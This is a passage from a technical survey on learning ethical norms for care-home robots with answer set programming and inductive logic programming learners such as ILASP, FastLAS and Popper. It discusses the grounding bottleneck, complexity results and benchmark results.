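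Each successive version of ILASP used more of this kind of reasoning. The first version added a separate constraint for every rule set that covered the positive examples but failed on a negative one. ILASP2 identifies why a rule set fails and excludes all others that would fail for the same reason. ILASP2i adds an example to its search only when the current rules get it wrong, and it can be over 100 times as fast as ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples. ILASP3 also handles large numbers of examples when some are mislabelled. Yet Law and colleagues report that none of these versions scales to large rule spaces, because each begins by computing the full space.

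The number of rules, R, therefore limits these systems before the number of possible rule sets, 2ᴿ, does. A system can discard most sets without checking each one, but it must still generate and store every rule. The insulin rule is about 80 characters long. At that length, the 1.05 billion rules for 200 conditions would fill 84 gigabytes as plain text, ten times the memory of the computer on which Wang and colleagues tested their learner.

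Because the list grows so fast with L, long rules are the hardest to learn. Cropper and colleagues conclude that systems which list all their rules in advance cannot learn rules with many literals. In practice, designers limit rule length, and ASPAL has parameters for this. If the limit is too low, the right norm may not be on the list. The learner will then return no solution or cover the cases with several narrower rules. Newer learners such as FastLAS avoid building the full list.

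### Building rules from the cases

XHAIL and the older learners also avoid it, because they build their candidates from judged cases. Each condition is either true or false in a given case, so the learner considers only that version. With the 39 conditions in the table, one case leaves 92,171 possible rule bodies of up to four conditions instead of 1,392,171.

This saving can disappear as facts are added to the background knowledge, because the kernel rule includes every permitted literal that is true. The third person in the insulin rule could be anyone in the care home, and each additional person can add up to 17 conditions about their health, role and promises to the owner or the asker. With 30 other people on record, a single kernel rule could have 532 conditions, most of them irrelevant to the verdict. Cropper and colleagues add that rules built this way are likely to contain redundant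 literals. For example, if the background knowledge records that someone is a nurse, an employee and an adult, all three can end up in the rule.

Training time also depends on the number of examples. Katzouris and colleagues report that XHAIL trains much more slowly than ILED because its kernel set has to account for all the examples at once. ILED can also slow sharply as batches grow. In one experiment, it took about 30 seconds with batches of 50 examples and almost 15 times as long with batches of 100.

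### The worst case

Computer scientists also classify problems by how hard their worst instances are. In *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) prove that deciding whether an ILASP task has any solution is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ. This class is one level above NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, given the right evidence. Solving a Σ₂ᴾ problem means deciding whether some choice holds up against every possible objection.

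Borelli and Dovier, in *Learning from Answer Sets via Single-Shot Disjunctive ASP Encoding*, write the difficult part of the learning task as a formula with the same structure:

∃h₁ … ∃hₛ ∀y₁ … ∀yᵥ ψ

Each h determines whether the program includes one of the s candidate rules, and each y is the truth value of one of v facts. The formula is true if some choice of rules gives a program with no answer set that matches a negative example. Without negative examples, the problem is only NP-complete, because one suitable answer set for each positive example is then enough to show that a choice of rules works.

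A "negative example" here excludes something from every answer set, which is stricter than what the term meant for the insulin rule. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* notes that one positive ILASP example can hold all the positive and negative examples of a conventional task. Hal's six verdicts would fit in a single positive example, with three facts to include and three to exclude, so the insulin task is one of the easier kind. Law and colleagues likewise place XHAIL's type of learning in NP.

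Learners of XHAIL's type, which solve the easier kind of task, cannot learn norms that are constraints, such as "never call both the nurse and the doctor". A constraint only removes answer sets. If one of the remaining answer sets fits the examples, it would also fit them without the constraint, so the learner never has a reason to add it. XHAIL can still learn a prohibition that has a head, as in the insulin case. Learning preferences, by contrast, does not move ILASP's tasks into a harder class.

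The result for ILASP implies that no algorithm can solve every such task in time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless some widely held conjectures are false. This limit is a property of the problem, so it would also apply to a neural network that had to answer correctly every time. The result does not imply that typical tasks are slow. Deciding whether an ordinary answer set program has an answer set is NP-complete, yet companies use ASP to configure products and safety systems. Speed can also vary a great deal within a complexity class. Borelli and Dovier translate the whole learning task into one ASP program, and their system is faster than every version of ILASP on many benchmarks. The norm-learning tasks published so far are too small to show whether larger ones would be hard in practice.

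The complexity class also leaves out two kinds of work. It measures difficulty relative to the size of the input, which includes every candidate rule. A billion rules would be a lot of work even for an algorithm that read each one only once. *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016) also notes that the theorem applies only to tasks without variables. For a norm about people, the system must ground the rules first, and the resulting program can be far larger than the one the designer wrote.

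## What grounding costs

Most ASP systems use a two-stage approach called ground-and-solve. A grounder replaces the variables in every rule with constants, and a solver then searches the variable-free program for answer sets. In clingo, a widely used ASP system, the grounder is gringo and the solver is clasp. The solver assigns truth values one at a time, works out what follows from each choice, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Mazzotta and Ricca point out in *ASP Essentials* that grounding often uses up the available time or memory before this search can start, a problem researchers call the grounding bottleneck.

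A rule with v variables, each of which can stand for d constants, has up to dᵛ instances. Suppose the care home's robot has a norm about disclosure: do not tell Y about X's illness while Z is present at time T, unless Z is entitled to know. In ASP this could be:

```
forbidden(Y, X, T) :- ill(X), present(Y, T), present(Z, T),
                      not entitled(Z, X).
```

Here `forbidden(Y, X, T)` means the robot must not tell Y about X's illness at time T. With seven people and ten time points, the rule has at most 7 × 7 × 7 × 10 = 3,430 instances. With 50 people and 1,000 time points, it has at most 125 million, which would take about 10 gigabytes to store as text.

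### When a grounder can skip instances

Grounders often produce far fewer instances than this. Gringo starts from the facts and keeps a list of every statement that could be true. It creates an instance of a rule only if all the positive conditions are on the list. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) explains that the smaller program has the same answer sets as the full one. If five of the 50 people are ill and the robot's records show three people in the room at each time, the disclosure norm has 5 × 3 × 3 × 1,000 = 45,000 instances instead of 125 million. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (Beiser, Woltran and Hecher, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a rule applies to any three points in a network that are all linked to each other. A chain of 100 points has no such three, so the grounder produces no instances of the rule.

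If no statement depends on its own negation, the grounder can determine whether each statement is true, leaving no work for the solver. The disclosure norm meets this condition when the robot has a record of who is ill, present and entitled to know. Checking a known norm against a recorded situation therefore takes little computation.

The reduction disappears when the conditions are still undecided. If the robot is planning visits and can choose who will be in the room, any of the 50 people could be present at any of the 1,000 times. That gives 12.5 million instances even if only five people are ill.

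*Diminution* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. When clingo planned with every object in the home, it spent an average of 144 seconds on grounding and 7 seconds on solving. The ground program reached 464 MB and grew by about 51 MB with each step of the plan. Clingo timed out on 62% of the tasks. For those tasks, the averages include only the steps it completed, so they understate what a full plan would require.

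The researchers then had a language model sketch each plan, and grounded the program only over the objects relevant to the sketch. Grounding time fell to 13.6 seconds, the size of the ground program to 40 MB and the timeout rate to 5%. The tests favoured this method because the researchers chose tasks that still had a solution with the reduced set of objects.

Leaving things out is riskier with norms. If the robot leaves out Z, no instance of the disclosure norm covers him, and the robot may discuss X's illness in front of him. Leaving out furniture would be safer than leaving out people. Yang and colleagues call a reduced set of constants admissible if every solution it gives can be extended to a solution of the full program. They prove that checking this is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true.

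### Many rules and many examples

A learner has to ground rules that it will later reject. As Law and colleagues explain, the first two versions of ILASP translate the whole learning task into an ASP program for clingo. According to *Inductive general game playing* (2019), this program represents every example and every rule in the hypothesis space. The grounder cannot skip a candidate rule merely because the final hypothesis will not include it. A rule can also have different consequences in different examples, so each example may need its own copy. The maximum is therefore

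instances = candidate rules × examples × dᵛ.

With 1,000 candidate rules that have the same variables as the disclosure norm, 100 examples, seven people and ten times, there are 343 million ground instances. The finished norm alone has at most 3,430.

ILASP2i works with fewer examples at a time, but it still has the same grounding bottleneck as ASPAL when the hypothesis space is large, according to *Inductive general game playing*, which tests whether learners can work out the rules of games. For these tests, the researchers extended ILASP2i to build only the candidate rules relevant to the examples in use, and made this easier by excluding recursive rules and invented predicates. *Making sense of sensory input* reports that ILASP scored 40% correct on the game tasks, compared with 36% for Metagol, another ILP system.

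Another way to reduce the work of grounding is to give each example a context, a small set of facts that applies only to that example. Suppose there are 100 judged cases, each about four people at one moment. If they all share background facts about 50 people and 100 times, a candidate rule like the disclosure norm has up to 12.5 million instances. If each case has its own context, the rule has at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 instances per case, or 6,400 in total. FastLAS also builds its candidate rules from one example at a time.

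Contexts do not reduce the number of candidate rules, and someone has to decide which facts to include for each case. If the context omits a visitor sitting behind a curtain, the learner treats the conversation as private.

### Numbers, distances and time

Robots constantly produce measurements, which can take many values. If a camera locates people to the nearest centimetre in a room ten metres square, there are a million possible positions, and a rule that compares two positions has up to a trillion instances. A robot that records the time every second has 86,400 time points a day, so with 50 people the disclosure norm has up to 10.8 billion instances.

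Real-valued domains are especially hard to ground because their values cannot all be listed. Cropper and Dumančić report that learners based purely on ASP struggle with such domains because most ASP solvers need a finite ground program. Even finite structures can be too large to ground. A ground table of every ordering of the 128 ASCII characters would need 128! entries, a number with 216 digits.

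The simplest solution is to do the calculation before grounding. Sensor software can compare two positions and pass on a single fact such as `close(ada, ben)`. It can also record only the moments when something changes. An hour in which people enter or leave a room 12 times then needs 13 intervals instead of 3,600 seconds. But somebody has to decide how near counts as close. If the judged cases suggest that two metres is too near for a private conversation but acceptable for a greeting, a learner that receives only `close` cannot learn the difference.

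Popper, the learner in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), uses ASP to propose rules but keeps numbers out of it by learning programs in Prolog, an older logic programming language that can calculate with lists and real numbers directly. The 2020 version cannot handle mislabelled examples, and its rules do not use negation as failure, so it is poorly suited to norms with exceptions. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* describes an ASP system that passes constraints to SMT solvers, programs that can reason about arithmetic without listing every value. This system solves programs that are already written and does not learn rules.

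The problem also affects some neural learners. *Learning programs by learning from failures* notes that ∂ILP, which uses a neural network to learn rules, requires its background knowledge to be a finite set of ground facts.

### Ways to ground less

Splitting a rule is sometimes enough. The disclosure norm can become two rules:

```
unsafe(X, T) :- ill(X), present(Z, T), not entitled(Z, X).
forbidden(Y, X, T) :- present(Y, T), unsafe(X, T).
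```

Each of the two smaller rules has only three variables, so with 50 people and 1,000 times it has at most 2.5 million instances. Together they have at most 5 million, instead of 125 million for the original rule. A tool called Lpopt can find such splits automatically. This split works because no condition mentions both Y and Z. If the norm applied only when Y and Z were strangers, all four variables would be linked and the rule could not be split this way.

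**Lazy grounding** mixes grounding with solving. The system starts with the facts and creates only the rule instances that the solver currently needs. As the solver makes choices, new statements become true and the system creates the instances that depend on them. In the planning example, it creates instances about Z at time T only after the solver tries a plan with Z in the room.

The disadvantage is that the solver works with only part of the problem at a time. Lazy solvers also lacked several of the search techniques that make ordinary solvers fast, such as restarting a search that has gone badly. *Advancing Lazy-Grounding ASP Solving Techniques* adapts these techniques to lazy grounding.

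**Compilation** replaces ground rules with program code. Mazzotta and Ricca explain it with the constraint `:- a(X), a(Y), X<Y`, which allows `a` to be true of at most one number. An ordinary grounder would write out the constraint for every pair of numbers. A compiler instead writes a short procedure that makes `a` false of all other numbers once the solver makes it true of one. The system must still generate individual statements, such as `a(1)` and `a(2)`, but not every combination of them. Compilation can slow the search when ordinary grounding would have been feasible, because the solver has no ground rules to guide its choices. The compiler ProASP therefore lets the user ground some rules and compile the rest.

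**Body-decoupled grounding** grounds each condition of a rule separately. Besin, Hecher and Woltran, in *Body-Decoupled Grounding via Solving*, developed it to move work from the grounder to the solver. Suppose the disclosure norm is a constraint on the robot's plans:

```
:- tell(Y, X, T), ill(X), present(Z, T), not entitled(Z, X).
```

The method works as follows:

1. It grounds `tell(Y, X, T)` for every Y, X and T, which gives 2.5 million combinations. It does the same for `present(Z, T)`, with 50,000 combinations, and for the two smaller conditions.
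2. For each combination it adds a short rule, which says that the norm is respected if that one condition fails.
3. The solver has to establish that for every choice of X, Y, Z and T, at least one condition fails.

The ground program is then about 2.55 million rules long, plus some overhead, instead of 125 million.

The size of the grounding depends on a, the largest number of arguments in any predicate, and no longer on the number of variables in the rule. For a constraint, the size is about dᵃ. A rule with a head also needs a check that something justifies each conclusion, which raises the size to d²ᵃ, or d³ᵃ if conclusions can depend on each other in a circle. *FastFound* (Beiser, Gebser and colleagues, 2025) reduces d²ᵃ to dᵃ⁺¹ by choosing the remaining variables one at a time for each possible conclusion.

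The original disclosure rule has four variables and a predicate with three arguments. The exponent is 4 for ordinary grounding, 6 for the older decoupled method and 4 for FastFound, so decoupling would not help. Decoupling helps when a rule has many variables but each predicate has few arguments. It also raises the complexity of the solver's task by one level, from NP to Σ₂ᴾ, the class that contains ILASP's learning tasks.

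**Automated hybrid grounding** chooses a grounding method for each rule. Beiser, Woltran and Hecher's program, newground3, uses ordinary grounding for any rule whose conditions the grounder can settle by itself. For other rules, it first checks whether splitting the rule would help. It then uses the data to estimate the size of the ordinary ground program, as a database estimates the size of a search result, and uses decoupling only if that would produce a smaller program.

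### Benchmark results

Beiser, Woltran and Hecher tested newground3 on 1,000 problems that are hard to ground, with limits of 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory. Gringo's output led to a solution in 218 of them, and that of I-DLV, another standard grounder, in 281. Newground3 raised these numbers to 566 when it used gringo for its ordinary grounding and 710 when it used I-DLV. The problems were mostly puzzles about random networks, taken from earlier work on decoupled grounding, so they suited the method. On 8,509 problems where the search was the hard part, the difference was under 1%. (In Beiser (2025), *Novel techniques for circumventing the ASP Bottleneck*, the improvement over gringo appears as about 35%. This is a share of all 1,000 problems, and the number solved more than doubled.)

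When it compiled the constraints, ProASP solved 389 of the 500 hard-to-ground problems it could run. On the same problems, gringo solved 149, newground3 solved at most 288, and Alpha, a lazy-grounding system, solved 147. Alpha did much worse when the search was hard, solving 183 of the 1,640 problems it could run, compared with 1,255 for gringo.

The ranking changes with a different task. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) uses a simplified version of an industrial problem from Siemens, in which a system has to put things into cabinets and cabinets into rooms without mixing different people's belongings. Each system had an hour and 32 GB of memory. Semmelrock and Friedrich also ran most of the systems incrementally, adding a few people's things at a time and keeping all earlier placements.

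| Method | Most things placed at once | Most things placed incrementally |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grounding (clingo) | about 400 | 2,850 |
| Lazy grounding (Alpha) | about 2,100 | not tested |
| Compilation (ProASP) | 350 | 5,900 |
| Body-decoupled grounding (an earlier newground) | 50 | 400 |
| Constraint-aware guessing (clingo) | not tested | 6,200 |

Alpha's result depended on search advice that the researchers wrote for this problem. The earlier version of newground did badly because the solver could not finish the work decoupling passed to it. Constraint-aware guessing, the researchers' own method, removes choices that contradict earlier placements before the grounder writes them out. For example, once a thing is in one cabinet, the method removes the option of putting it in another.

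Real systems can have 30,000 components and more complicated requirements. Semmelrock and Friedrich estimate that ordinary grounding for such a system would need more than 5 exabytes (5 billion gigabytes) and 10,000 years. The estimate extrapolates a long way from 400 things, but it makes clear that a faster computer would not be enough.

The incremental approach assumes that earlier decisions never need to change. A robot might plan its visits this way, one day at a time, but the approach is a poor fit for learning norms because a new case can reveal an exception to a rule the learner has already accepted.

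### Grounding and norm learners

It is not yet known how much these methods would help an ILP system. The benchmarks above cover networks, planning and configuration, but no learning tasks. Early versions of ILASP rely on clingo, which grounds in the ordinary way, and switching to another system may take some work. For example, ProASP does not yet support choice rules, a common way to state that a candidate rule may be included or left out, so a learner would have to encode that choice differently.

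There is also little evidence that grounding has held back norm learning so far. Researchers have mostly blamed the search for rules and the shortage of judged cases, and MedEthEx does not use ASP. The published domains are far too small to strain a modern grounder. The insulin rule has 70 instances, whereas a single constraint in the cabinet problem has about 252 million with 400 things and 80 cabinets, and clingo could still solve that problem within an hour.

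Grounding would take much more computation for a learner that had to consider thousands of candidate rules about dozens of people over long periods. Such a learner could reduce this computation by using small contexts and splitting its rules, but having fewer candidate rules to ground would help most.

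## Learners that search fewer rules, and what they give up

Before they search, ASPAL and every version of ILASP list all the rules that the mode declarations allow. FastLAS and Popper, both from 2020, find rules without this list, and later tools cut the search further. But none of these tools can produce every kind of rule that ILASP can, and some of the kinds they can't produce are common in norms.

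### Building candidates from the cases

*FastLAS* (2020), by Law, Russo and colleagues, presents an ASP learner that builds its candidate rules from the examples. For the flying-bird vocabulary, ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS keeps one when D'Asaro gives it a single example. This comparison slightly overstates FastLAS's advantage, because five of the ten are headless constraints, which FastLAS cannot learn, and more examples would add candidates. On larger tasks, though, Law and colleagues report in their ILASP paper that FastLAS's set is often many orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. If the task has a solution, FastLAS's set always contains at least one best solution.

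For example, a care-home robot might have to learn when it must not enter a room, using records that show whether the resident is asleep, is bathing or has raised the alarm.

| Case | Asleep | Bathing | Alarm | Verdict on entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | forbidden |
| 2 | no | yes | no | forbidden |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | allowed |
| 4 | no | no | no | allowed |

Each condition can be plain, negated or absent, so there are 27 possible rule bodies. FastLAS reduces them in four steps:

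1. It writes the longest rule that is true of each forbidden case. Case 1 gives "forbidden if asleep, not bathing and no alarm", and case 2 gives "forbidden if not asleep, bathing and no alarm". It does the same for the allowed cases, but those rules only mark a boundary. A shortened version of one of them would forbid something the teacher allowed.
2. It looks for what the rules for the forbidden cases have in common. They share only one condition, so "forbidden if no alarm" becomes another candidate.
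3. It shortens each candidate as far as the boundary permits. The rule from case 1 becomes "forbidden if asleep and no alarm", and the rule from case 2 becomes "forbidden if bathing". The shared rule drops out because it would forbid case 4.
4. Clingo picks the best set from the remaining candidates. Here it needs both.

"Forbidden if bathing" is a bad norm, because it keeps the robot out when a resident raises the alarm from the bath. The learner still chooses it, because no judged case covers that situation and the shorter rule has a lower penalty. Law, Russo and colleagues had the same concern in computer security, where a short rule learned from sparse data may let too many people in. FastLAS therefore lets the user define how rules are penalized. If the designer adds five points to the penalty for any prohibition without `not alarm`, step 3 produces "forbidden if bathing and no alarm"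 instead. The exception for emergencies then comes from the designer, not from a judged case.

In their original experiments, Law and colleagues found that FastLAS was significantly faster than the other ASP-based learners. It was at least as accurate, although its hypothesis space was much larger.

A small set of candidates can still take a long time to compute. D'Asaro measured this on a toy task with eight objects, where the correct rule needs two variables. FastLAS took 0.06 seconds when he allowed two variables per rule, 0.09 seconds with three and 1.7 seconds with four. With five, he stopped it after two minutes. In the completed runs it learned the same rule and never kept more than two candidates, so the extra time went into working through the ways of filling the variables. The disclosure norm already has four variables. Norms often also need a condition that two people are different,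 and in D'Asaro's task, adding such a condition at four variables made learning take about four times as long.

A recent medical application kept the vocabulary small for this reason. *LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) used FastLAS to learn rules for recognising Alzheimer's disease from the brain scans of 304 people, half of whom had the disease. Each scan measures connections between 84 brain regions, which form 3,486 possible pairs. A statistical model first picked out the most relevant connections, and FastLAS learned rules about only those. The best version beat a decision tree and matched a support vector machine, but did slightly worse than a random forest and a neural network that used all the features. This kind of filter would be riskier for norms. An alarm from the bath is rare, so a statistical model might discard that condition even though it matters most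 when it happens.

### Learning from failed rules

*Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) describes Popper as a loop with four stages: generate, test, combine and constrain. An ASP solver generates a short hypothesis, and Prolog tests it on the examples. If the hypothesis covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, Popper saves it as promising. It then looks for the smallest combination of promising hypotheses that covers every positive example. It also turns the test result into a constraint that removes other hypotheses, and the loop starts again.

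Suppose Popper gets the four cases above, with the absence of an alarm recorded as a positive fact, `quiet`. It might first try "forbidden if alarm", which matches none of the forbidden cases. Adding a condition can only make a rule match fewer cases, so Popper discards every longer rule that contains `alarm`. It might then try "forbidden if asleep", which matches case 1 but also the allowed case 3. Any more general rule would also match case 3. "Forbidden if bathing" and "forbidden if asleep and quiet" match no allowed cases, and together they cover the forbidden ones.

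Popper can discard the most rules when a short one fails. With 20 conditions, none of them negated, and at most four per rule, there are 6,196 possible rule bodies. If a rule with one condition matches no positive example, Popper can discard 1,160 of these bodies. If the failed rule has two conditions, it can discard 172, and if the rule has four, it can discard only that rule's body.

The example needed `quiet` because Popper in its basic form learns definite rules, which cannot contain `not`. This restriction explains part of Popper's speed, since allowing negation would raise the number of rule bodies from 6,196 to 87,441, and it also makes the pruning valid. If Popper had to learn both a prohibition that applies unless an action is `excepted` and the rule that defines `excepted`, adding a condition to the second rule would exempt fewer actions and so forbid more. A more specific hypothesis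 could then cover cases that the original missed, so Popper could no longer discard it safely.

A designer can supply positive substitutes such as `quiet`, but must know beforehand which missing facts will matter. Current versions have dropped other early restrictions and can handle mislabelled examples, which the 2020 version could not. Popper also learns recursive rules, which FastLAS does not.

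### Discarding rules in advance

The extended insulin vocabulary allowed many absurd rules. Shrinker, the program that Cropper and colleagues describe in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space*, finds such rules automatically. It examines the background knowledge before learning starts, ignores the judged cases, and looks for four kinds of pointless rule. In a care home they might be:

- rules whose conditions can never hold together, such as being both a resident and a visitor
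- rules with an implied condition, such as "is a nurse and is an employee"
- rules that repeat themselves, such as two conditions about a resident's room when every resident has only one
- rules with a condition that is always true, such as having some age or other.

The insulin vocabulary's 39 conditions allow 92,171 rule bodies of up to four plain conditions. Excluding bodies in which a person makes a promise to themselves or has two roles leaves 42,678.

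Cropper and colleagues tested Shrinker with Popper on 419 tasks, including games, visual puzzles, drug design and film data. Shrinker had ten seconds for preprocessing and Popper had an hour to learn, and the researchers ran each task ten times. They separately tested a method called symmetry breaking, which removes rules that differ only in the names of their variables. For example, these two rules have the same meaning:

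```
forbidden(A) :- promised(A, B), cares_for(B, C).
forbidden(A) :- promised(A, C), cares_for(C, B).
```

The method puts the variables in alphabetical order and discards any rule that skips a variable it has not already introduced. The rule with `promised(A, C)` skips B, so the method discards it and keeps its duplicate. Cropper and colleagues prove that the method always keeps at least one version of every rule. Some duplicates remain, because finding them all is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, for which no fast general method is known.

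| | Shrinker | Symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 419 | 449 |
| Learning significantly faster | 42.5% | 29% |
| Learning significantly slower | 4.3% | 3% |
| Time saved on the faster tasks | mean 20 minutes | mean 6.4 minutes, median 54 seconds |
| Time lost on the slower tasks | mean 1.2 seconds | mean 3.2 minutes, median 2 minutes |

In the best cases, the gains are much larger. According to the Shrinker paper's abstract, ten seconds of preprocessing can cut learning from over 10 hours to 2 seconds. Neither of the two long runs the paper discusses individually matches those figures. One went from 6.5 hours to 1 second and the other from 10 hours to 33 seconds, so the abstract may combine different tasks or runs. Symmetry breaking cut the time Popper spent generating hypotheses from over an hour to 17 seconds on a puzzle about trains, with nine variables per rule. Popper without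 help often hit the time limit, so many of the ordinary gains are underestimates. Still, Shrinker made no significant difference on more than half the tasks, and giving it 100 seconds instead of ten slowed learning about as often as it sped it up.

Shrinker lowered accuracy on 24 tasks and raised it on 15. Cropper and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a quirk of Popper, which cannot use the same variable twice in one condition and sometimes needs a rule that Shrinker has removed as repetitive.

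None of the tasks is normative, so it is unclear how much of this would carry over to norms. Implied conditions would probably be common in a care home's records. Removing rules that contain them was the most effective part of Shrinker, and by itself it sped up 36.8% of tasks. Symmetry breaking would help less with short norms. The disclosure norm has three variables in its head and only one, Z, that occurs only in the body, so Z has no other variable to swap with. On the train puzzle, symmetry breaking helped most when rules could have eight or nine variables.

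Shrinker also assumes that its background knowledge has no errors and that anything missing from it is false. This could be a serious problem for a robot in an open setting. If no current resident also works at the home, Shrinker will infer that residents are never employees and remove every rule that mentions both. If a retired nurse then moves in and keeps a part-time job there, the learner cannot express a norm about her until someone updates the records and runs Shrinker again. Cropper and colleagues have not extended Shrinker's guarantees to rules with negation as failure. They explain that even when a rule can never apply, another rule may need the negation of its conclusion.

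### Rules that change as cases arrive

A robot that works for months receives its cases gradually. ILED, the learner in the customer-service chatbot, handles this by revising its rules after each batch. Katzouris and colleagues designed it to keep a compressed record of the examples that each rule covers, so each revision needs at most one pass over the old data. In their tests on video and public-transport data, ILED's rules were as accurate as XHAIL's, and it could process datasets too large for XHAIL.

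ILED needs data without errors, because it tries to find rules that agree with every example so far. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2016), in *Online Learning of Event Definitions*, introduced a successor called OLED that tolerates errors and never returns to an old example. OLED starts with a rule that is too general and considers which condition to add. It scores each option between 0 and 1 on the examples as they arrive, and waits until the leader is clearly ahead of the runner-up. After n examples, the required lead is

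ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted risk of choosing wrongly. With a risk of 5%, the required lead is 0.1 after 150 examples and 0.01 after about 15,000.

This suits video, which supplies thousands of frames, but it does not suit published ethical data. Hal's six verdicts about insulin would require a lead of 0.5, half the scale. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but twenty verdicts about the same resident might not be.

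OLED gives up some reliability for speed. It scores each rule separately, whereas XHAIL and ILED search for rules that work correctly together, so OLED's final set can still get training cases wrong. The current version of FastLAS can save its analysis of old examples and load it when new ones arrive. D'Asaro explains that the result is always as good as learning from everything at once. However, FastLAS has to keep data about every past example.

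### Recognising meetings on video

The main test for OLED used CAVIAR, the video collection from which Wang and colleagues took their 1,000 examples. Actors play the scenes, and the CAVIAR team annotated by hand both what each person is doing in each frame, such as walking or standing still, and what people are doing together. The learner receives the individual activities along with each person's position and direction, and has to find rules for when a joint activity starts and stops.

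For example, a rule might state that two people start moving together when both are walking, they are less than 25 pixels apart and their directions differ by less than 45 degrees. Another might end the activity when one of them stands still and they are more than 30 pixels apart. A hand-written axiom states that the activity continues between those moments. Many duties have the same form. A duty to keep a visitor away from an infectious resident starts with a positive test and has to end at some point. Hal's rule about COVID-19 could not express this.

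Katzouris and colleagues report that OLED was about as accurate on CAVIAR as learners that process all the data at once, and trained much faster. It also did better than hand-written rules and matched ILED. However, accuracy depends heavily on the annotations, as Wang and colleagues found when they corrupted a small share of them.

FastLAS can learn from the full stream of CAVIAR data, which has tens of thousands of examples, each covering the change from one frame to the next. D'Asaro ran it on one training set and obtained 13 rules for meetings. In one, a meeting starts when two people are active and within 25 pixels of each other. Another sets the limit at 24 pixels when one person is active and the other inactive. A meeting ends if either person starts running. When D'Asaro repeated the run, the number of rules stayed the same but the distances changed, because several sets of rules had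 the same score.

That hardly matters for counting meetings, but it would for a norm about privacy. A robot might keep 25 pixels away from a conversation after one training run and 24 after the next, and could give no reason for the difference. The designer would have to set such a threshold or supply cases that settle it.

CAVIAR shows that symbolic learners can handle large amounts of data once people have described it. The learners worked from annotators' labels of who was walking and who was standing still, not from pixels, and the vocabulary for those labels was fixed before learning began.

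### Permission rules in an organisation

Access control is closer to ethics, because its rules state who may do what. An organisation decides which employees can read, change or approve which files, and its computer records supply the facts: a person's role, the project a document belongs to and the action requested. Establishing these facts takes no human judgement, unlike deciding whether a sales reply exploits emotions. A learner takes a log of granted and denied requests and tries to recover the policy behind it.

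Law, Russo and colleagues built FastLAS for this problem, and their reasons apply to norms in general. Letting the wrong person in is often worse than keeping the right person out, but the reverse may be true in an emergency. A learner that always prefers the shortest rules cannot account for this difference. D'Asaro gives a small example log with one granted request, from a manager with high clearance, and one denied request, from a staff member with low clearance. "Managers may" and "people with high clearance may" fit the log equally well, and FastLAS chooses the rule about managers. When D'Asaro adds a one-point penalty for mentioning roles, FastLAS chooses the clearance rule from the same log, so who gets access depends on the scoring function.

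Contradictory verdicts raise a similar issue. A FastLAS user can attach a penalty to each example, which counts against the learner's rules if they get that example wrong. In D'Asaro's test, two examples contradict each other, and learning the rule adds a penalty of 1. When the examples have penalties of 3 and 1, FastLAS learns the rule that fits the example with the larger penalty. When he swaps the penalties, it learns no rule. This lets FastLAS handle disagreement between ethical advisers, which ILED could not do, but somebody must decide how much weight to give each adviser's verdict.

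D'Asaro also repeated one of the original full-size experiments. The access-control log it used is artificial, although Law and colleagues describe it as real-world. The requests come from a project-management case study, and a known policy determined each decision. A request has up to 13 attributes, and the first training set contains 409 grants and 40 denials. FastLAS took about 20 seconds on a laptop. D'Asaro tested the rules on held-out requests from ten splits of the data.

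| | All examples must fit | One-point penalty per misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules learned | about 55 | about 9 |
| Precision (share of grants that were correct) | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Recall (share of permitted requests granted) | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.929 | 0.974 |

The F1 of 0.929 closely reproduces the published 0.928. Many of the 55 rules memorise the log. One gives a particular user access to everything, and another opens all of one department's resources. With penalties, the learner does better to get an odd case wrong than to write a rule for it, and the resulting policy is short enough to take in at a glance. It lets anyone read, employees do anything, managers handle budgets and accountants set costs.

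These F1 scores make the policies look better than they are, because about 91% of the requests in the first training set are grants. On data with that mix, granting every request would score 0.953, which is higher than the 55-rule policy. The nine-rule policy scores higher still, but at a precision of 0.950 it would grant roughly 21 of every 40 requests that it should deny, compared with about 18 for the 55-rule policy. These errors barely lower F1 because denials are so rare, yet a permission system exists to prevent them. Giving denials a larger penalty than grants might reduce these errors, but the policy would probably also refuse more legitimate requests.

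### Norms that do not fit

Restrictions on the form of rules matter more for norms than for games, because a norm may need several unusual features at once. The table gives examples of norms that each learner cannot learn directly, with a way around each restriction.

| Learner | What it cannot learn | A norm this excludes | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastLAS | recursion | you may enter if someone who may enter has invited you | the designer writes the rule for chains of invitations |
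| FastLAS | choice rules | call the nurse or the doctor, whichever you like | the designer lists the options, and FastLAS learns which are violations |
| FastLAS | preferences | avoid harm first, then respect the resident's wishes | the learner classifies individual options as acceptable or not |
| Popper, basic form | negation as failure | stay out unless there is an alarm | the designer adds a positive predicate such as `quiet` |
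| ILED | rules from data with errors | any norm on which the judges disagree | use OLED, or FastLAS with penalties |

In 2020, FastLAS also could not learn a predicate unless the examples mentioned it directly. This is awkward for norms because people often report violations rather than permissions. In one of D'Asaro's examples, the background knowledge defines a fault as doing something that is not permitted, and the learner has to work out what is permitted from a log of faults. The original algorithm finds no solution. A newer one, which is usually slower, finds the rule by reasoning backwards from the faults. According to the *FastLAS* project page, this ability was added in the second release, which a 2021 paper describes. Law and colleagues had expected that release to allow recursion too, but version 2.2.0, which D'Asaro used in 2026, still does not.

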